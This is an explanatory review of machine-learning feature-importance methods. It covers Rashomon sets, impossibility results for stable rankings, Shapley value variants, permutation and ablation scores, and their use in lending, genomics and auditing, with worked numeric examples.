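In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) defines the Rashomon set as all models of a chosen kind whose expected error, plus any penalty for complexity, is below some threshold.

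A feature's importance can vary greatly within such a set. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) scored features from 0 (no importance) to 1 (the most important feature in a model). Among near-optimal decision trees, the scores of two features recording people's prior offences ranged from 0 to 1. One of these features scored close to 0 or close to 1 in most trees, but when the set included other kinds of model, many of its scores were between 0.25 and 0.6. The range of good models therefore depends partly on which kinds of model the analyst considers.

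*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared feature rankings based on the single best tree with rankings based on about 10,000 near-optimal trees. On a bank dataset, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.22, which rose to 0.64 when the best 100 trees were used instead of the single best one. On a diabetes dataset, the single best tree gave a correlation of 0.71.

Sometimes near-optimal models differ only in which of two correlated features they use. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026), which searches for near-optimal linear models with few features, found one feature appearing in place of another with a similar importance score. The paper suggests that the two features are correlated and nearly interchangeable as predictors.

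### No ranking can suit every good model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about rankings. They define three properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

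Suppose one model gives centimetres a higher score than inches and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models. Whichever comes first, the ranking is unfaithful to the model that scores the other higher, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The proof assumes only that two models rank some pair of features in opposite orders. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the theorem matters only to the extent that the assumption holds in practice.

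The argument applies whenever two features play the same role in the data and the training method treats them alike. Swapping the two inputs of a good model then gives an equally good model with the two scores exchanged. Each order is equally likely, so any fixed order is wrong for half of the models. The argument does not require correlation, since two independent features of equal importance could also swap places in the ranking. Correlation makes the problem worse because a model can shift credit from one feature to the other with little loss of accuracy.

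Comparing rankings can also exaggerate the disagreement between two models' scores. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99, and the models are f = x1 and f = x2. At the point (1, 1), the interventional scores are 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second. The conditional scores are 0.505 and 0.495 for the first model and 0.495 and 0.505 for the second. The ranking reverses under both methods, but the conditional reversal hardly matters because each score changes by only 0.01.

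Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional scores do not avoid the problem when the features have equal effects. This is true of the order of the features, but their experiment did not test the claim because it used the software's interventional setting.

### Boosted trees

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unequal the credit becomes in gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses one of two correlated features, they expect later trees to keep favouring it. They assume that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and that these counts follow a simple formula based on the correlation ρ. The favoured feature's score should then be 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's.

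This result is much less secure than the theorem about rankings. The Lean proof confirms that the ratio follows from the assumptions, but not that boosted trees satisfy them. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.26, while the ratios of split counts in the simulations were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. For the shallowest trees, adding a fitted constant brings the formula much closer to the simulation results. Caraker and colleagues accept that their bounds are only rough predictions. Using Lean did expose two contradictions in an early version of the assumptions.

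### How often rankings change

In the Wisconsin breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour cells, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. When Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models, their ranking by importance was nearly random, with a reversal rate of 48 per cent. Correlation alone was not enough to cause frequent reversals. Two other features in the same data had a correlation of 0.82 but a reversal rate of only 2 per cent, because one was clearly more important.

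It is less clear how similar in importance two features have to be. Two simulations both used a correlation of 0.9 and features whose true coefficients differed by 0.2, but the reversal rate was 48 per cent in one and zero in the other.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is, training 20 boosted-tree models on each with different random seeds. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had a pair of features, with a correlation above 0.5, that more than 10 per cent of the models ranked in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 71 had a pair correlated above 0.5 and 52, or 68 per cent, were unstable. The unstable share was 35 per cent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent among the rest.

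They call 68 per cent a lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate of disagreement is just 10 per cent. But a single pair can make a whole dataset count as unstable, which can push the figure up. A pair with a true rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of being counted as unstable, so a dataset with a hundred such pairs would probably have several counted that way. The pairs also include features that matter little to the predictions.

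The paper's introduction says the most important feature changes in 68 per cent of the datasets, but the survey did not measure that. The survey shows that most of these datasets contain at least one pair of correlated features that is hard to rank.

The ranking also depends on the training settings. Boosted trees are usually trained on random samples of the rows or columns. When Caraker and colleagues turned this sampling off and kept the data fixed, all 50 models gave the same ranking.

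### Averaging over models

They propose training at least 25 models independently and averaging their scores. This reduced reversals among correlated features to below 1 per cent in one simulation and to between 3 and 4 per cent in another.

How many models an analyst needs depends on the gap between the two features' average scores, Δ, and on how much the difference between their scores varies from model to model, which has a standard deviation of σ. To keep the reversal rate at 5 per cent, the number of models should be about

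M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

For worst perimeter and worst area, this comes to about 120. With 25 models, the reversal rate for that pair was still 30 per cent. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with 50, but they trained only 50 models, so every average over 50 used the same models and could not vary.

If two features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them stably. Their average scores get closer together, but two independent averages would still rank the features in opposite orders half the time. To get a stable result, the analyst has to declare a tie when the average difference is small compared with its statistical error, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

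*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a companion paper, tested a more elaborate procedure called DASH. It trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones, selects up to 30 that rely on different features and averages their scores. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 between features, DASH's rankings from repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.977 with each other. Retraining one model with different seeds and averaging the scores did just as well, while the usual practice of explaining the single best model gave 0.958. On the breast cancer data, the difference was much larger, with 0.376 for the single best model and 0.925 for DASH.

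One large model with as many trees as the whole DASH collection gave the least stable rankings, at 0.938. Caraker and colleagues take this as evidence that training trees in sequence causes the instability. But the large model also predicted less accurately, with an error of 0.733 compared with 0.591, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sequential training.

The companion paper also reports that DASH gives more accurate rankings. But the paper measures accuracy against an equal split of credit within each group of correlated features, which favours averaging, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge. Their results show that averaging makes rankings more reproducible, but they don't show that correlated features should share credit equally.

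### What the average explains

Interventional scores are linear in the model, so averaging them across models with their plus and minus signs kept gives exactly the scores of a combined model that averages the predictions. If half of the lasso models use height in centimetres and half use height in inches, their average scores for the person one unit above average height are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as the ridge model's scores. DASH keeps the signs, but *The Attribution Impossibility* uses a simpler version that averages absolute values, and those averages are generally not the scores of any combined model.

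A bank could use the combined model for its decisions and give these scores to refused applicants, but Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging only the explanations and leaving the bank's model as it is. They simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features. For 43 per cent of the refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models was used. Averaging gave everyone a stable reason, but for some applicants it would not have been the main reason in the model that refused them. The instability matters to a bank that retrains its model every month, or to an auditor who wants to know whether the findings will still apply after retraining, but it does not make the explanation of a particular decision wrong.

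Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, examined how averaging affects a list of important genes. The study used 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue, one for each combination of 100 levels of regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients) and 100 ways of dividing the patients into training and test sets. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2, for example, was in the top 50 for the strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 divisions and never for the weakly regularised ones.

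Bensmail then simulated researchers who each choose a range of regularisation levels, average the scores and report the top 50 genes. A typical list shared 41 genes with the closest single model. Which model was closest depended mainly on where the researcher centred the range (rank correlation 0.92). HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 lists that used a conventional range. Of those 50 lists, 43 combined the genes of strongly and weakly regularised models more fully than any model the researcher fitted.

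In a second test, Bensmail refitted the model from a published biomarker study on 20 resamples of its patients. The closest refit contained only 23 of the 50 genes on the averaged list, and no gene on the list was in the top 50 of all 20 refits. Each gene may be supported by some of the models, but presenting the list as how an accurate model makes its predictions would describe a model that nobody had tested.

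The average is also an uncertain guide to the data, because it reflects how often the training procedure produces each kind of model. If lasso chose centimetres in nine runs out of ten, the average scores would be 0.9 and 0.1. If the software always chose the first column, they would be 1 and 0 and perfectly stable. The data would contain no reason to prefer centimetres in either case. Averaging gives the two columns equal credit only if training chooses them equally often, and DASH deliberately varies its models to achieve this.

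Perfectly even sampling would still not give the scores that Catav and colleagues want for explaining data, because copies of a feature would share the credit. In Example A, the most accurate models all use X1 alone, so averaging their interventional scores gives the proxy a score of zero, although the proxy predicts much of the outcome by itself. The average describes which features good models use, and these may differ from the features associated with the outcome.

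### Reporting a range instead

Another option is to report how much a feature's score varies among good models. Bensmail describes several methods of this kind. Fisher and colleagues (2019) calculate the lowest and highest importance a feature has in any good model. Laberge and colleagues (2023) keep only the comparisons on which all good models agree, which leaves many pairs of features unranked.

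Donnelly and colleagues extend the range to allow for features that nobody measured. They want to know how important a feature would be in the best model that could also use the missing features. Fixing the missing features' values would turn that model into a model of the measured features alone, with a different version for each set of values. The analyst assumes that no version's error exceeds a certain limit. Every version then belongs to the Rashomon set with that limit as its threshold, so the range of scores across the set includes the score of every version. They widen the range further to allow for limited data and for the difference between the measured data and the complete data.

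When the method was applied to credit risk data, the percentage of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance was clearly important as the only feature. As other features were added, the range for its importance came to include zero, while an existing external estimate of the borrower's risk remained important. The result depends on the assumed limit, which cannot be determined from the data. A more generous limit makes the range safer but wider, and eventually too wide to be useful.

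Ranges for single features can also hide what good models have in common. In the example with height in centimetres and inches, every perfect model uses at least one of the two columns. But each column's interventional score ranges from 0 to 1 across these models, so someone who saw only the two ranges might think a good model could ignore height. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to score the columns as a group or look at both scores in each model, as Dong and Rudin (2020) do with variable importance clouds.

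## Whether the purpose settles the choice

If no single score can explain both the model and the data, an analyst could decide which to explain and choose the score to match. Chen and colleagues recommend interventional Shapley values for someone who wants to be "true to the model" and conditional ones for someone who wants to be "true to the data". They support each recommendation with one experiment. They add that the model dummy axiom is not necessarily useful in general.

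### Resetting a loan applicant's features

For the first experiment, Chen and colleagues took records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default. The features included the borrower's age, the number of open bank accounts and the amount requested. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time from the top. After each change they recorded the model's predicted log odds of default. They reasoned that a good explanation should show applicants which changes lower their predicted risk fastest. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted log odds far more than following the conditional one.

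Conditional scores did worse because an applicant who follows them may change a feature the model ignores. In Example A, an applicant at the row (0, 1) would reset the unused proxy X2 first, and the prediction would not change.

However, the result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so resetting feature i to its mean lowers the log odds by βi(xi − μi), which is the feature's interventional score. An applicant who resets the features with the highest interventional scores first therefore gets the largest possible fall at every step. The experiment shows how far the conditional ranking falls short of this, but it could not have favoured the conditional scores.

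It also changes only the model's inputs. A real applicant can't reset their age, and paying off a debt may also change several other entries on the form.

The guarantee disappears when the model is not linear. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as typical neural networks, no way of using a feature's score to infer whether raising that feature would raise the output is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The theorem covers any method whose scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, provided that a feature's score depends only on its own term when the model is a sum of one-feature terms. Interventional Shapley values meet both conditions. The scores also reflect how the model behaves on baseline rows far from the applicant, so two models can have the same scores for an applicant even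 though one model's output rises and the other's falls when the applicant's income increases slightly.

An example from Kumar and colleagues shows how a score can mislead someone deciding how to change a feature. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and its only feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0, so someone with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2 and a score of 2. Because the score is positive and x is above average, this person might try to raise x further, but the output is already at its maximum. Choosing between interventional and conditional scores does not help, because they are the same when there is only one feature.

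Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. If an applicant wants to know whether asking for a smaller loan would help, the bank can run the model on smaller amounts.

### Finding the genes behind an outcome

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model, computed both kinds of Shapley value for many patients, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 chosen genes up to each position in the list than the other ranking did, and both did better than a random order.

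When genes are correlated, lasso may drop the one that truly affects the outcome. That gene's interventional score is then zero, but its conditional score can still be substantial. Chen and colleagues conclude that biologists choosing genes for further tests should not insist on the model dummy axiom, because many other models might represent the biology equally well.

They then repeated the experiment with an elastic net, which combines the penalties of lasso and ridge regression and so tends to spread weight over correlated genes. Interventional scores found more true genes with this model than with lasso, and about as many as the conditional scores had. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the slowest part of the conditional calculation took 6 hours on a 2018 laptop, even though it had to be done only once. For a linear model, that part depends on the correlations between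 genes but not on the individual patient.

The elastic net result weakens the case against the dummy axiom. Interventional scores satisfy the axiom whichever model they explain, so the poor result with lasso came from combining the axiom with a model that drops informative genes. A biologist who is free to choose the model can keep the axiom and use a different model, but that doesn't help someone who has to learn about the disease from an existing lasso model.

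Because the drug response is simulated, the correct answer is known, which would be impossible with a real response, and the real gene measurements keep the correlations realistic. But the simulated response is a plain sum, so a linear model has exactly the right form. The experiment can't show how either score would perform if genes mattered only in combination, if an unmeasured cause affected both the genes and the response, or if the disease changed the activity of some genes.

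The test is also stricter than the argument it supports. Chen and colleagues want to spread credit among all the genes that are informative about the outcome, but their test counts only the 40 true genes as correct. Any other gene counts as a mistake, even if it is closely correlated with a true gene and predicts the response well. If the model had the right coefficients, only the true genes would have interventional scores above zero, so the interventional ranking would be perfect.

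The conditional ranking could then be the worse one. Suppose Y = X1 + 0.3 × X3 and the model has learned this formula exactly. X2 is a proxy whose correlation with X1 is 0.8, X3 is independent of both, and all three features have variance 1. The average size of the conditional score is 0.32 for the proxy and 0.24 for X3, so the proxy outranks a real cause. This mistake was less likely in the simulation because all 40 genes had the same coefficient. The simulation is therefore better evidence that conditional scores can compensate for a sparse model's arbitrary selection of features than that they describe the data correctly.

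### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22", because conditional scores depend on which columns the analyst counts as features and interventional scores depend on impossible rows. They cite Dylan Slack and others, who exploited such rows to make discriminatory models look fair.

Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a flaw, because each is meaningful in the right application. That reasonably answers the dispute over value functions. But Kumar and colleagues also object to the Shapley axioms themselves, and switching value functions does not answer that objection.

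One of their examples is a model that multiplies independent features, each with a mean of zero. With two features and the row (10, 0.1), the prediction is 1. If only one of the values is known, the expected prediction is still zero, so each feature scores 0.5. Yet raising the first feature by 1 would raise the output by only 0.1, while raising the second by 1 would raise it by 10. The equal scores make sense as a measure of which features the prediction depends on, since it needs both, but they don't show which change would have the larger effect.

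Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, but Shapley values compare a prediction with the average prediction, which may be a result that nobody gets. People are also selective about causes. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because long wings require it, whereas neither mutation is necessary. If the value function is 1 when long wings result and 0 otherwise, a beetle with both mutations has Shapley values of 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. For a beetle with only one mutation, temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each, so temperature no longer gets the larger share.

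Some evidence suggests that the scores don't help people much in practice. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 reviews of cases such as credit applications and possible fraud. The 37 participants included professional fraud analysts. None of the versions reliably made their decisions more accurate. With conditional scores, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times those with no explanation, but the odds of a correct decision were almost the same (0.99 times). Ordinary interventional scores had no clear effect on either.

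If the purpose is to help an analyst judge a case, this study gives no reason to choose either version and some reason to be wary of the conditional one. It did not test whether the scores help engineers find bugs or scientists choose genes.

### Matching each score to a conclusion

Another approach is to ask what someone can conclude from each score. Ewald and colleagues begin their guide with a data scientist who wants to know what affects bicycle rentals. The data cover 731 days and 12 features, and a random forest explains 90 per cent of the variance on test data. The data scientist scores the features by ordinary permutation and by ablation. Both methods put temperature and season in the top six, but the rankings differ, and the data scientist doesn't know which to believe.

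The two rankings support different conclusions. A positive ablation score indicates that a feature such as temperature contains information about rentals that the other features do not. A positive permutation score shows only that shuffling that column makes the model's predictions worse. Shuffling also breaks the feature's correlation with the other features, so the score may be positive even if the feature has no association with rentals.

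Ewald and colleagues work out the conclusions that a score above zero permits, and the conditions under which it does so.

| Score above zero | Permitted conclusion | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature association | The feature is associated with the outcome | The models are the best possible |
| Ordinary permutation | The feature is associated with the outcome | Given the outcome, the feature is independent of the other features |
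| Ablation | The feature is associated with the outcome given all the others | The models are the best possible |
| Conditional permutation | The feature is associated with the outcome given all the others | None, if the redrawn values come from the right distribution |
| Shapley value for explained variance | The feature is associated with the outcome given some subset of the others, possibly an empty one | The model is the best possible |

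A score of zero justifies the opposite conclusion only under stricter conditions. One is that the error measure must penalise mistakes in the whole predicted distribution, not just in its average.

One test of these rules used 10,000 simulated cases in which the outcome was Y = X4 + X5 + X4 × X5 plus a little noise. X3 was almost the same as X4, and X1 and X2 were almost identical to each other but unrelated to the outcome. One-feature association correctly picked out X3, X4 and X5. Ordinary permutation missed X3. In a linear model with interactions, it also gave credit to X1 and X2, because the model contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2, which cancels out until one of the columns is shuffled.

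Ewald and colleagues report that ablation correctly identified X5 as the only feature that adds information given all the others. Strictly, X4 also adds information, because it enters the formula directly and X3 only approximates it. With the best possible models, X4's ablation score would be 0.02 and X5's would be 2.01. On a chart, X4's score would look like zero, but the rules in the table depend on whether a score is exactly zero.

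### Importance relative to a chosen group

Ordinary and conditional permutation are the two extremes of a more general method. König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, let the analyst choose a group of variables, G. The analyst replaces each value of feature i with a random draw from its distribution given the variables in G, and measures how much the error rises:

RFI(i, G) = E[L(Y, f(X*))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

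X* is the row with the redrawn feature, and L measures the error of a prediction. This is ordinary permutation if G is empty and conditional permutation if G contains all the other features.

In Example A, with the model f = x1 and squared error, X1 scores 2 when G is empty and 0.72 when G contains X2. The 64 per cent drop equals the share of X1's variance that X2 can predict. X2 scores zero in both cases because the model does not use it. König and colleagues prove that this holds for any feature the model does not use, whichever group the analyst chooses. The method therefore satisfies the model dummy axiom but still shows that the model relies on information that X2 also carries.

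G can include variables that the model never received, which helps detect redlining. If a lender's model uses neighbourhood but not race, an auditor can add race to G and see how far the score for neighbourhood falls.

König and colleagues simulated a more complicated audit, in which the fitted model was close to f = x3 + x4. X1 might stand for sex, and X2 for a factor that the auditor accepts as a reason for different decisions. X1 affected X3 only through X2, but affected X4 by a separate route. Adding X1 to an empty group lowered the scores of both X3 and X4, but adding it to a group that already contained X2 lowered only the score of X4. The auditor could conclude that X4 carries information about sex that X2 does not account for.

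This is more informative than a single conditional Shapley value for sex, but the auditor has to decide which factors are acceptable. The method still requires estimating the distribution of the feature given G, and a small group still produces unrealistic rows.

### Separating what a feature does alone from what it does with others

In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) argue that one number per feature hides too much. They divide each feature's score into what the feature predicts alone, what it adds through interactions, and what it gains or loses because it is correlated with other features.

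The method starts with the best possible prediction, f. It then finds the best approximation to f that is a sum of two parts, one using only feature i and the other using only the remaining features. Call these parts g_i and g_rest, and let h = f − g_i − g_rest be whatever the sum cannot reproduce. With v as the explained variance before dividing by the variance of Y, the ablation score is

ablation(i) = v(i) + Var(h) − Dep

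Dep = Var(E[g_i | X_rest]) + Var(E[g_rest | X_i]) + 2 Cov(g_i, g_rest)

Var(h) is the contribution of interactions. The first two terms of Dep measure how well the features in each part predict the other part. The covariance is positive if the two parts tend to push the prediction in the same direction and negative if they tend to push it in opposite directions.

In one of their examples, students get 4 exam points for doing their homework and 4 for studying at least ten hours. Half the students do each, and 75 per cent do either both or neither. Homework alone explains 9 units of variance, as does studying alone, but together they explain only 12. There is no interaction, so Var(h) is 0. The first two terms of Dep add up to 2 and the covariance term is 4, so Dep is 6. Homework's ablation score is therefore 9 + 0 − 6 = 3. Someone who saw only this score might think homework is a poor predictor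 of a student's result.

The table applies the formula to three earlier examples, with each figure given as a share of the outcome's variance.

| Feature | Alone | Interactions | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy X2 in Example A | 0.64 | 0 | −0.64 | 0 |
| Noise-cancelling X2 in Example B | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| One of two coins, where the outcome is 1 if they differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

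The noise-cancelling feature and the coin are each useless alone but useful with another feature. The coin helps through an interaction, while the noise-cancelling feature helps because it is correlated with the disturbance in X1.

The value function alone cannot always distinguish between these reasons. König and colleagues compare two outcomes that each depend on two features. In one, the features are independent and their effects add up. In the other, the features have a correlation of 0.5 and interact, and the interaction adds 26 per cent of the variance, which exactly cancels what the correlation takes away. In both cases, each feature alone explains half the variance and the two together explain all of it. Shapley values, MCI, ablation and every other score computed only from the value function are therefore the same for both outcomes.

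They also applied the method to data on 6,496 wines. Ablation scores suggested that residual sugar was one of the best predictors of a wine's quality rating and that citric acid was irrelevant. The decomposition showed that sugar's score came from its relationship with other features, especially density. Sugar makes wine denser, but the two have opposite effects on the rating, so each hides the other's effect unless the model includes both. Citric acid was among the best predictors by itself but shared most of its information with volatile acidity.

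If the parts are reported separately, the analyst doesn't have to decide whether shared information deserves credit. This takes three extra model fits for each feature, and each result describes that feature relative to all the others combined. To find out that citric acid overlaps with volatile acidity in particular, the analyst has to repeat the analysis for pairs. The parts still describe prediction, so they can't show whether adding citric acid would improve a wine.

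### What a purpose leaves open

Naming a purpose rules out some axioms. If an applicant asks which of their answers the bank's model used, that question has a correct answer whatever axioms the bank prefers, and a score that credits an unused feature is wrong. This is a stronger position than Sarpong and Commey's. They say that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

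But "explaining the model" covers several questions. A loan applicant may want to know why they did worse than the average applicant, or than a neighbour who got a loan. Baseline Shapley can answer either question with a change of baseline, and it satisfies the same axioms both times, but the features' scores can be quite different. "Explaining the data" also covers several questions. Catav and colleagues would give a redundant gene full credit, while a biologist looking for genes that add something new would give it none. Even for the narrower aim of choosing features, Fryer and colleagues found that no single version of the Shapley value is reliable in every case.

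Reasonable requirements can conflict even when the purpose is specific. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) considers explanations meant to help people get a better decision. If a change within reach would work, the explanation should point towards such a change. It should also not change abruptly when the input changes slightly. The paper proves that for some models no attribution method can meet both requirements.

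Suppose a lender approves small unsecured loans and large secured ones but refuses everything in between. The loan amount should have a negative score for applicants near the bottom of the refused range, who should ask for less, and a positive score for those near the top, who should ask for more. If the score changes smoothly between the two, it must be zero somewhere in the middle. An applicant at that point would get no advice, even if a change in either direction would get the loan approved.

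Someone with a specific question may not need attribution scores, and so may not need to choose axioms for them. A bank that wants to know whether a smaller loan would change its decision can run the model again with the smaller amount. Ewald and colleagues similarly note that a direct statistical test can show whether a biomarker is associated with a disease, and that some importance methods are needlessly complicated for this. Attribution scores are more useful when someone has many features and no specific question yet, but that is also when the purpose helps least in choosing axioms.
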